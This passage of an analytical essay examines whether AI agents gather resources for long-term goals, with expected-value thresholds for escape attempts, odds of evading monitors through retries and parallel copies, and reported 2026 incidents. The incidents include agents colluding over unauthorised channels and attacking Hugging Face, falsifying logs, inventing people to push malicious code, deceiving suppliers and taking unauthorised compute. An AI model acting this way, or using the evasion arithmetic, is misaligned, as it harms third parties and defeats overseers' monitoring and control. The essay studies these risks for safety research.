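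He also proves that no measure of power can correctly rank every pair of situations for an agent whose goals are unknown. In a version with ten possible outcomes, one situation lets the agent rule out any outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the remaining nine equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first situation, where a good result is certain instead of 92% likely. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%. Predicting which situation a random agent would choose therefore requires knowing more about how its goals arise.

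The ranking is clearer near the top. Absolute power means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected value can prefer another situation to it. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects arguments from instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless those agents already expect very good results or seeking power has very serious drawbacks. The arguments predict much less about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't control everything, and seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want.

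The condition that an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power is hard to meet if doing so takes many steps. Tarsney says he would most like someone to work out the case where the agent has only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing. He leaves it open because the answer depends on the distribution of the agent's goals and on how much it would lose.

In the simple case of the junction, suppose that gaining power lets the agent choose from so many final states that the best is worth almost 1, while its alternative is a single random state worth between 0 and 1. With a 0.46 chance of success, trying for power is optimal for about 73% of random agents if failure leaves them with an average outcome, and for 46% if it leaves them with nothing. If failure leaves them with an outcome worth −0.5, the share falls to 19%. If that outcome is worth less than about −0.86,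 no agent should try.

These shares come from a single distribution of goals and an alternative worth 0.5 on average. An agent that expects almost nothing from its alternative gives up very little by trying, so it may accept a much lower chance of success.

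## When a low chance of success does not deter

In the junction example, trying for power was the best choice for many random agents, even though they would probably fail. So a low chance of success doesn't by itself show that an agent won't attempt a plan. The decision also depends on what the agent gets if it succeeds, if it fails and if it doesn't try.

### The threshold

Let V be the value of success, F the value of failure and B the fallback value. As shown earlier, attempting a plan with completion probability P is worth F + P(V − F). The agent should try if this is more than B, so the condition is

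P > (B − F) / (V − F).

A 100-step plan in which each step has a 0.95 chance of success succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If failure is worth 0, the agent should attempt the plan when the prize is worth more than about 169 times the fallback. If each step taken subtracts 1% of the fallback's value from the payoff, this threshold rises only to about 202 times the fallback, because the agent takes about 20 steps on average before the plan ends.

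The table shows the threshold for a prize worth 100, and the longest plan that clears it at p = 0.95 if steps are free.

| Value of failure | Fallback value | Threshold chance | Longest plan worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 31 steps |
| −100 | 20 | 60% | 9 steps |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 103 steps |
| −100 | 0.5 | 50% | 13 steps |
| 0 | 0 | any chance above zero | no limit |

A poor fallback lowers the threshold because the agent gives up little by trying. In the last row it gives up nothing, so even a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking. A penalty for failure can deter an agent with a poor fallback, but only if the agent can avoid the penalty by not trying. Suppose an AI system expects its operators to delete it next week, and the penalty for a failed escape is also deletion. If the two outcomes are equally bad for the system, B equals F and the threat has no effect.

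### When no prize is large enough

A big enough prize can no longer always justify the attempt if the agent's utility has an upper limit. Utility is the number the agent assigns to each outcome, and the agent maximises its expected value. If the limit is M, the threshold can never fall below (B − F)/(M − F), whatever the plan offers.

Suppose failure has a utility of 0 and the fallback has 1% of the maximum utility. At p = 0.95, the agent should refuse any plan longer than 89 steps. If the fallback has 10% of the maximum, the limit is 44 steps, and at 50% it is 13.

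A cap on utility can affect the decision even when the prize's utility is below the cap. Suppose an amount of money x has utility x/(x + k), which rises towards 1 and reaches one half at x = k. An agent with a fallback of 0.003k should attempt the 100-step plan only if the prize is at least about 340 times the fallback, twice the multiple it would need if utility were proportional to money. With a fallback of 0.005k, the multiple rises to about 1,050, and with 0.006k, no amount of money is enough.

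Bounded utility therefore restrains agents that already expect a fairly good outcome. It restrains an agent much less when its fallback is worth about as much as failure, because even a modest prize can then be a large improvement. A designer who relies on the bound also has to ensure that the agent's fallback is well above the bottom of its utility scale.

### Trying many times

A plan that fails 99.4% of the time may still be likely to work if it can be tried repeatedly. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in j attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ʲ, the same formula as for alternative routes within a plan. For the 100-step plan, 117 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 388 give a 90% chance.

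Repeated attempts are worthwhile only if failures are nearly harmless. The plan fails about 168 times for each success, so the attempts lose value on average if each failure loses more than 1/168 of what a success gains.

Failure can also end the series. Suppose somebody notices each failed attempt with probability d and then prevents any more. The agent's chance of eventual success, Q, is its chance of succeeding now plus its chance of failing unnoticed and starting again:

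Q = P + (1 − P)(1 − d)Q.

Solving for Q gives

Q = P / (P + (1 − P)d).

An agent that can keep trying until someone notices a failure succeeds 37% of the time if 1% of failures are noticed, and 5.6% of the time if 10% are. For its odds to be even or better, someone must notice no more than about 0.6% of failures. Monitoring that misses most failures can therefore still be very effective against an agent that needs many attempts.

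### Many copies of one system

A company can run the same AI model many times at once, so a hundred attempts may take no longer than one. But if the operators shut down every copy after catching one, copies that start together are easier to stop than a single agent that keeps trying. Success takes 100 steps, and every copy that fails does so by then, so the operators have a chance to notice every failure before any copy finishes.

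Suppose the operators notice 1% of failures and react at once. An agent that makes up to 117 attempts one after another succeeds about 32% of the time. If 117 copies try at the same time, the chance that one succeeds before the operators stop them all is only 16%. That chance peaks at about 17% with 78 copies and falls to about 0.6% with 500, no better than for a single copy.

Copies also tend to share weaknesses. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the plan contains a step this model can never do, and a 10% chance that it doesn't, in which case each copy independently succeeds 5.9% of the time. A single copy still has a 0.6% chance of success overall. But the chance that at least one of 117 copies succeeds falls from 50% to about 10%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 10%.

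Whether the other copies matter to a copy's decision depends on its goal. If all the copies want the same thing and any one of them can achieve it, they can treat their attempts as one joint plan. If each copy cares only about its own success, the others don't improve its prospects, and it should still compare its own 0.6% chance with its own threshold. But people who would suffer from a success face the combined chance of all the attempts, even if the copies don't coordinate.

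### Believed and actual reliability

An agent decides whether to attempt a plan based on its believed chance of success, which may be far from its actual chance. Suppose success is worth 100, failure 0 and the fallback 20, so the plan is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds 20%. An agent that completes each step with probability 0.95, but believes the probability is 0.99, expects to complete a 100-step plan 37% of the time. It therefore gives up a fallback worth 20 for a gamble worth about 0.6. Its error of four percentage points per step makes its estimate for the whole plan about 62 times the true probability.

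An agent that underestimates its own reliability declines plans it could complete. Measured success rates on long tasks therefore help predict which tasks an agent will attempt only if the agent knows roughly how reliable it is.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, language models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could partly distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability increased.

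The second experiment offered each model a series of nine contracts for such tasks. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. Declining earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model would complete successfully would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each model saw the results of its earlier attempts, and the experiment used 512 such series.

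Some models learned to be more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit. Even after repeated failures, all the models kept predicting success rates above 50%.

The models' choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given their own estimates. Barkan and colleagues therefore blame the bad decisions mainly on the estimates. Several models were also risk-averse, so they accepted far fewer contracts when their confidence fell slightly. The more profitable models gained mostly by accepting less work and became only slightly better at picking the right tasks.

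The third experiment is closest to a long plan. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem.

If a model's estimates are accurate on average at every stage, their average over a fixed set of problems should stay about level, because gains in confidence on some problems offset losses on others. But all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They gained confidence quickly on the problems they went on to solve and more slowly on the ones they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. In four of the ten models, the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first. The models that reasoned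 at length before answering did no better than the others.

These results have some limits. In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve a short task before giving its estimate. They had no human comparison for the coding tasks, though they cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their own answers to trivia and picture questions about as well as people did. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and a 70-call software problem is much shorter than a plan to gather resources for use years later.

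Still, the results are a reason to doubt that agents will recognize their own unreliability and hold back. Overconfidence makes an agent attempt too much, but it also leads to failures that somebody may notice. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge currently limits several kinds of risk. In a cyberattack, for example, one failed action can expose the attacker, so an agent that can tell in advance which actions will fail is more dangerous. They warn that models' self-knowledge could improve quickly.

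### Agents that expect to be stopped

An agent's attitude to risk can also change when it might run out of money or be shut down. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. The agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero.

The rule encourages gambling because the agent can't lose more than its remaining budget. The agent therefore ignores any damage beyond that amount, as the owner of a company with limited liability might. But the rule also encourages caution, because stopping means losing all future rewards.

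In the worked example, an AI assistant can answer a person in three ways. The assistant's budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person leaves if it runs out.

| Answer | Possible changes in satisfaction | Expected change | Expected change with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

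The moderate answer is best for the person. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, a loss of 20 or 100 would take only 10 from it, so it chooses the extreme answer, which is less likely to go wrong.

With a low budget and many rounds left, the assistant asks for more detail instead. In the example, it stops choosing the risky answer once the number of remaining rounds passes a threshold between 100 and 200. A rough calculation puts this threshold at about 180. Building up a safe budget one point at a time takes about nine rounds longer than gambling, which loses about 63 in rewards. A 5% chance of having to stop lowers the expected reward by about 0.35 for every remaining round, so at about 180 rounds the two losses are equal. With a large budget, the assistant can ignore the danger of stopping and choose the moderate answer.

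Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help when the budget is low, because the assistant already ignores most of that penalty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest increasing the reward for a safe alternative instead, which improves the fallback in the threshold formula. This works in the example because the safe alternative, asking for more detail, can never produce the worst outcome. If every available action could produce it, changing the rewards might not be enough.

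The model assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities and has a single resource, so it can't show how often real AI systems would behave like this. It also only weakly supports the fear that an agent facing shutdown will attempt a long plan. The reckless agent in the model has little time left, and if it has only ten steps, it can't finish a 100-step acquisition, however little it has to lose. It might first try a short gamble to keep itself running, and start the long plan only if that worked. An agent with a small budget but plenty of time for a long plan has a strong reason to avoid risky steps.

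### Planning in an unpredictable world

An agent might try a long plan and still be no better at it than its opponents. Barak and Edelman argue in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They compare planning to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over a few days but loses its advantage over longer periods. Companies and countries are also hard to predict, because they depend on many people who react to one another.

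They compare two imaginary firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AIs. They think the AI engineers would be very useful, because others can judge a program or a bridge design on its merits. An AI chief executive would have much less of an advantage, because its strategy might take years to produce results and nobody could check it beforehand. They argue that the contest that matters is between AIs with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals.

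Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman conclude that quick information processing matters less for long-term leadership than for some shorter-term work.

They also apply compounding failure to training. If an AI is rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, and any action can lead to a dead end, the chance of learning anything from an attempt falls exponentially with the number of actions. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and see no reason why such training should consistently produce the same long-term goal. Agents have since learned to complete software tasks that take people many hours, so this obstacle has not confined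 AI to very short tasks, though these tasks are still far shorter than a ten-year strategy.

A simple calculation supports part of their argument about prediction. Suppose unforeseeable events ruin 3% of steps for everyone, and that people also make a mistake on 4% of the remaining steps, while an AI does so on 1%.

| Steps | People succeed | AI succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 67% | 18 points |
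| 50 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 10 points |
| 200 | effectively 0 | 0.03% | effectively 0 |

As with any small gain in reliability, the AI's advantage in percentage points nearly vanishes on very long plans, while its relative advantage keeps growing. It is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a 10-step plan and 4.7 times as likely on a 50-step plan. If the prize is enormous, or the agent can try many times, the relative advantage may matter more.

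### Replies to Barak and Edelman

*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* drew several objections from readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. One reader pointed out that the argument seems to imply people are already close to the best possible long-term strategists. Others questioned the Swedish scores. Boards choose chief executives for many qualities besides intelligence, which lowers the group's average score even if intelligence helps at every level. And data about people can't show how a mind far outside the human range would perform.

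Another objection is to the comparison with weather. In many chaotic systems, the effects of the starting conditions eventually fade. But wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time, so an early advantage may last even if nobody can predict the details. The reply was to separate a predictable trend, which simple methods capture well, from unpredictable changes that remain noise for everyone.

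That reply may be correct about forecasting, but gathering resources often requires little forecasting. Unpredictability can even make general resources more useful. For example, a traveller with money can take a taxi if her bus breaks down.

Several replies describe dangers that don't require an AI to be better than people at long-term planning. An AI whose advantage is in short technical tasks may choose plans made up of such tasks. One reader imagined an AI breaking into computer networks and copying itself widely, without first working out an elaborate strategy. Compounding failure is less of an obstacle to such a plan if it needs only a few steps, or if the AI can retry the steps that fail. The example still assumes that the AI could do the later, harder things needed to defeat people.

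A second danger could come from training on short tasks. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer when its new code performs well in the first hour after release. The AI might learn to fake the performance measurements, which takes only a short plan. If the company later discovers the deception and trains against it, the AI may become honest, or it may learn to hide the evidence for longer. Repeating this process could favour AIs that care about what people discover much later, even though nobody wanted a system with long-term goals.

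A third possibility is that an AI acquires a long-term goal by accident and does well in training so that its developers won't change that goal. Its immediate task is to earn a good score, which takes no special talent for strategy. The reader who described this called the conclusion speculative but plausible, and said it was an open empirical question whether training would favour such goals. Ordinary good work would also be the first part of a long plan, so the plan would add little risk of failure until the AI started to behave differently.

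Other readers discussed whether people would stay in charge. One asked how easily a person with AI advisers could become a mere accessory to the AI. Another thought that such a person would outcompete an equally capable AI acting alone, because others would trust the person more. Many of the steps in acquiring resources depend on somebody agreeing to lend money, sign a contract or grant access. An AI that people distrust would be less likely to succeed at each of those steps, however well it planned.

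## Whether current AI systems pursue distant acquisition

An AI system pursues distant acquisition only if it can carry out a long plan for gathering resources, starts that plan without being instructed to, and gathers the resources for a later goal. Evidence for one of these conditions isn't evidence for the others. A system may earn a lot of money because that is its task, or take a password nobody offered it because the password helps with its current task.

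Completed plans are evidence of ability, especially if the system then uses what it gathered and other people have reasons to resist. A system shows initiative if it gathers resources without being asked, especially when it could do its task without them. Of the three, it is hardest to establish that a system is gathering resources for a later goal, because money and computing power are useful for nearly anything. The best evidence would be a system that takes more than its task needs, accepts a worse result on the task to get the extra resources, or keeps resources and later spends them on something else.

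### Running a business

Simulated businesses give the most direct evidence of ability, since the assigned task is to make money. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees are simple jobs, but a run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model also had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop of irrelevant activity, and the models rarely recovered from those loops. These failures had no clear connection to when a model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up.

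Newer models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* starts each model with $500 and scores it by its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking with an average final balance of about $15,500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

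Astra multiplies its starting money by about 31. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result, but this figure is not an average of human players' results.

These balances can't be converted into a per-step success probability, because a year of selling snacks doesn't require every step to succeed. The business works like a modular plan, since money already in the account stays there when an order goes wrong. An agent can make many mistakes and still run the business quite well if none of them forces it to close. The benchmark also tests only the gathering half of distant acquisition, because the simulation ends once the money has come in, and the agent never has to protect it from anyone or spend it on a harder goal.

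Results with real customers are worse so far. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the goods and interviewed about 20 job applicants. The shop has made sales but no profit yet, which is weak evidence about Luna's ability, since many new shops lose money under human managers.

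Luna's handling of its staff is more informative. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and did nothing for months about an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after the lab prompted it to search its memory for existing policies. An agent gathering resources in secret would have nobody to remind it after a lapse like this.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the ventures it lists had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. The businesses are young and the losses small, but these results are far below the balances in the simulation.

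The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more worrying skills, those an AI system would need to copy itself without permission. It tests these skills, which include obtaining money and computing power, as separate tasks. A system can do well on each task and still be unlikely to complete the full sequence, unless it can retry the stages that fail. As with the vending machine, the testers assign the goal, so a good score is no evidence that the system would try to copy itself unprompted.

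### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a model trained to carry out workflows such as planning a trip or operating a graphical interface. Its developers reported that the model used computing resources without authorisation. Computing power helps with almost any goal, so this looks at first like a clear case of distant acquisition.

Whether ROME's unauthorised use of computing power was distant acquisition depends on what the computing power was for. An agent in training might take extra capacity to finish its current task, or it might come across the action while trying things out and repeat it because nothing stopped it. Neither would involve a later goal, so unauthorised use alone is evidence of initiative at most. The case for distant acquisition would be much stronger if ROME had kept the capacity after it stopped being useful for the task, or had given up reward in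 training to get it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators have looked much more closely at a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

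Each agent's assigned task, from a benchmark called ExploitGym, was to break into a piece of test software using one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw can't be used to break into 30–40% of the targets, so some agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

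METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI's set-up had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag at once. Hundreds of agents worked for days because of this belief, which they never successfully tested.

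In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. One agent could have several motives. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail.

The apparent aim was therefore close to the assigned task. Access to Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked, which might produce a pass. One leading agent hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own target. When other agents found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards. If it had wanted access for its own sake, the lack of a connection shouldn't have mattered.

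Some of the behaviour is harder to tie to the task. Agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some reasoned that greater general capabilities would be useful to their peers. Several damaged their own chances in experiments that could only help others. By 13 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR doesn't know whether or how they used it. The agents were gathering general resources for later use, but that use was only days away and, as far as anyone could see, consisted of more tasks of the same kind.

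A few agents reasoned much as the threshold formula for long shots would predict. An agent with an impossible task has a fallback worth almost nothing, so it should accept nearly any gamble. One agent that believed it had already spoiled its score decided to end its run for the group's benefit and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another thought its existing answer was more than 90% likely to pass. It considered a riskier trick, estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, and dropped the idea. These two passages come from more than a thousand very long records, so they illustrate the formula but don't test it.

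The shared messages also made the plan less fragile. One agent with little of its budget left passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more time. When an agent crashed during an experiment, the others warned one another not to repeat the experiment. A failure that one agent couldn't recover from removed only that agent from the group. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

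Nobody knows what the agents would have done with more time. Many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR couldn't find out why. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the records, and warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

In a personal essay for the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, one investigator called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. Both can be right, because a break-in does its victim just as much harm if the intruder was only pursuing a better score.

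### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Later the same month, AISI found that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions.

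Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project to approve the code. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

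The agent was trying to gain access and influence, which are useful for far more than a security challenge. But AISI explains that it acted to complete the challenge it had been set. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The fault can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond the task. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary.

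One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and it left accounts and files that later agents found and reused. The runs were therefore not independent, and the 8% of runs with unauthorised actions is a poor estimate of how often agents behave like this elsewhere. AISI can't yet say how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

In both July incidents, agents took access that nobody had offered, which shows that they can act on their own initiative. There is much less evidence that they were pursuing a distant goal. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarizes a METR risk report from May, says that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in its deployed systems. That finding predates the July incidents, and the summary is weaker evidence than the report itself.

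### Steady goals and inconsistent failures

An agent that gathers resources for a distant goal has to keep that goal through a great many steps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether models fail in that steady way or inconsistently. The study looks at how a model's answers vary and divides its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to give different answers on different occasions. The study defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. According to the study, failures dominated by bias should look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while those dominated by variance should look more like industrial accidents.

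Its main finding is that failures become more incoherent as models reason for longer, even when the study controls for task difficulty. In an artificial environment, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew. If this also holds for agents in the world, an agent would be less likely to complete a 500-step plan, because small chances of drifting from its aim compound over the steps just as failures do.

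The measure has a limitation that matters a great deal here. Suppose an agent pursues one particular wrong goal in a share q of its runs and behaves properly in the rest. Score each run 1 if it pursues the wrong goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the right answer is always 0. The average score is q, which makes the squared bias q² and the variance q(1 − q). The total error is q, so variance makes up a share

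1 − q

of it. If agents went wrong in 10 runs out of 122 and did exactly the same thing every time, variance would account for 92% of the error. High incoherence across runs is therefore compatible with a goal that appears rarely but controls the whole run when it does.

To find such a goal, researchers would have to follow individual runs and see whether the agent keeps the same aim from one step to the next. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident did, since they kept working on the scorer for days. They pursued a bad aim fairly consistently, but it came from their immediate task.

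### Why distant acquisition seems rare

The evidence fits rather badly with the idea, suggested by the arithmetic of compounding failure, that agents avoid long acquisition plans because they expect to fail. The agents that Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested overestimated their chances of success and kept doing so after repeated failures. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, often with no clear idea of how it would help them.

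Unreliability could still make distant acquisition look rare, because most attempts would end too early for anyone to recognise them. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, half of all attempts at a 100-step plan fail within the first 14 steps. An observer would mostly see fragments, such as an account that the system opened and never used again.

A second possibility is that current systems have no goals that reach beyond their tasks. This is the simplest explanation and fits the July incidents best, since the investigators could trace nearly everything the agents did to a score or a challenge. But an agent that runs for a few days has little chance to reveal a goal for next year. METR's investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, both of which bear on this question.

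Developers may also have trained the tendency out of their models. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview when they played the vending game. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such behaviour in Opus 4.8. That model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and it also earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models.

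If training produced the improvement, it was easily lost. Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when their training rewards it and then rationalize it. The latest three models it tested didn't collude on prices, but it caught all three deceiving suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Training has evidently not removed a general willingness to take things. It could have removed a narrower one, such as the willingness to take things when nobody has asked for a profit, but a game whose only goal is profit can't test that.

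Most agents have little opportunity to acquire resources for distant goals, a limit that is easy to underrate. They stop when their task ends, with no account, memory or successor to hold what they have gathered. When the agents at OpenAI found a place to store and share their work, more than 50 were using it within a few hours, but they used it for the tasks they already had. An agent that runs for months and controls its own budget would have much more opportunity to prepare for something else.

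Some systems may be pursuing distant acquisition without anyone noticing. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its evaluation as it ran, and discovered its incident when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. METR found at least 96 records in which agents had falsified some of their own logged actions, although all the cases it saw were small and obvious tests. A long-term plan might be harder to spot than any of these, because its early steps can look like ordinary work.

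When reviewers find no cases of distant acquisition, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably they would have recognised one. If they read 122 independent runs, recognise every case and find none, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 2.4% of runs. If they would recognise only one case in ten, that limit rises to about 24%.

The evidence mostly suggests that current AI systems are short-lived agents whose goals don't extend past the task. There is little evidence that they want resources for later but hold back because a long plan would probably fail. It is unclear how much training contributes to this, and cases of any kind could have been missed because detection is poor.

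### A test to separate the explanations

An experiment could vary the length and reliability of the route to a resource while keeping the resource's value the same. Suppose an agent has an ordinary task worth 20 points, which it is certain to complete with the means it already has. The environment also contains a resource that would raise the score to 100, but the instructions don't suggest getting it. Reaching it takes k steps, each with a probability of success p that the experimenters control, and any failure leaves the agent with nothing.

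An agent that maximises its expected score should try whenever pᵏ is above 20%, which means accepting routes of up to 15 steps at p = 0.90, 31 at 0.95 and 160 at 0.99. The experimenters can also compare routes with about the same chance of success, such as 10 steps at 0.95 and 51 steps at 0.99, which both succeed about 60% of the time. If only the risk of failure affects the agent's choice, it should have no preference between them. If it prefers the shorter one, delay or effort also affects its choice.

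That version tests whether an agent gathers resources for its present task. A second version would make the resource useless now but valuable in a later task the agent knows about, which is much closer to distant acquisition. A third would instruct the agent to get the resource, to test whether it can. Since agents often misjudge their own reliability, the experimenters should tell the agent its true odds of success in half the runs. They should also keep a complete action log that the agent can't alter.

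The explanations make different predictions about the second version:

| Explanation | As the route becomes shorter or more reliable | Another comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Attempts become common | Agents told to get the resource also fail on long routes |
| No such goal | Attempts stay rare, even if one safe step is enough | Attempts rise if the instructions supply a later goal |
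| Training against it | Attempts stay rare | An earlier version of the model, without that training, tries more often |
| Lack of opportunity | Attempts are common on every route with good odds | Attempts fall if the agent can't keep the resource after the run |
| Failure to detect | The complete log contains attempts | Reviewers using ordinary monitoring find far fewer |

The most informative test is one where the agent can reach the resource by a short, safe route. If an agent ignores a useful resource that it could get in a single step that is certain to succeed, compounding failure isn't the reason. The experimenters would then have to compare versions of the model to find out whether it lacks the goal or has learned not to act on it.

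Such a test would need about 62 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attempt rate of 10% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Four lengths and three levels of reliability make 12 settings, so one version of the test would take about 740 runs per model. That is affordable for short routes but expensive for long ones.

Parts of such a test already exist. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues held the stakes fixed, but its tasks led to nothing further. Pathworld, Fedus and colleagues' simulation, had routes of different lengths, but longer routes earned larger rewards, and the agents were small programs that learned only in that world. Vending-Bench has a long route and a general resource. It could test distant acquisition if the simulation ran for a second year in which the agent had a different goal and could spend its savings.

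A model might behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The experimenters could look for signs of this in its reasoning, but they might miss them. If an agent can get a resource only by breaking a rule, it may refuse out of obedience, and the experimenters would learn little about whether it would pursue the resource if allowed. The experiment should therefore include some ways to gain resources that break no rules, such as applying for a larger budget that the agent doesn't need yet.
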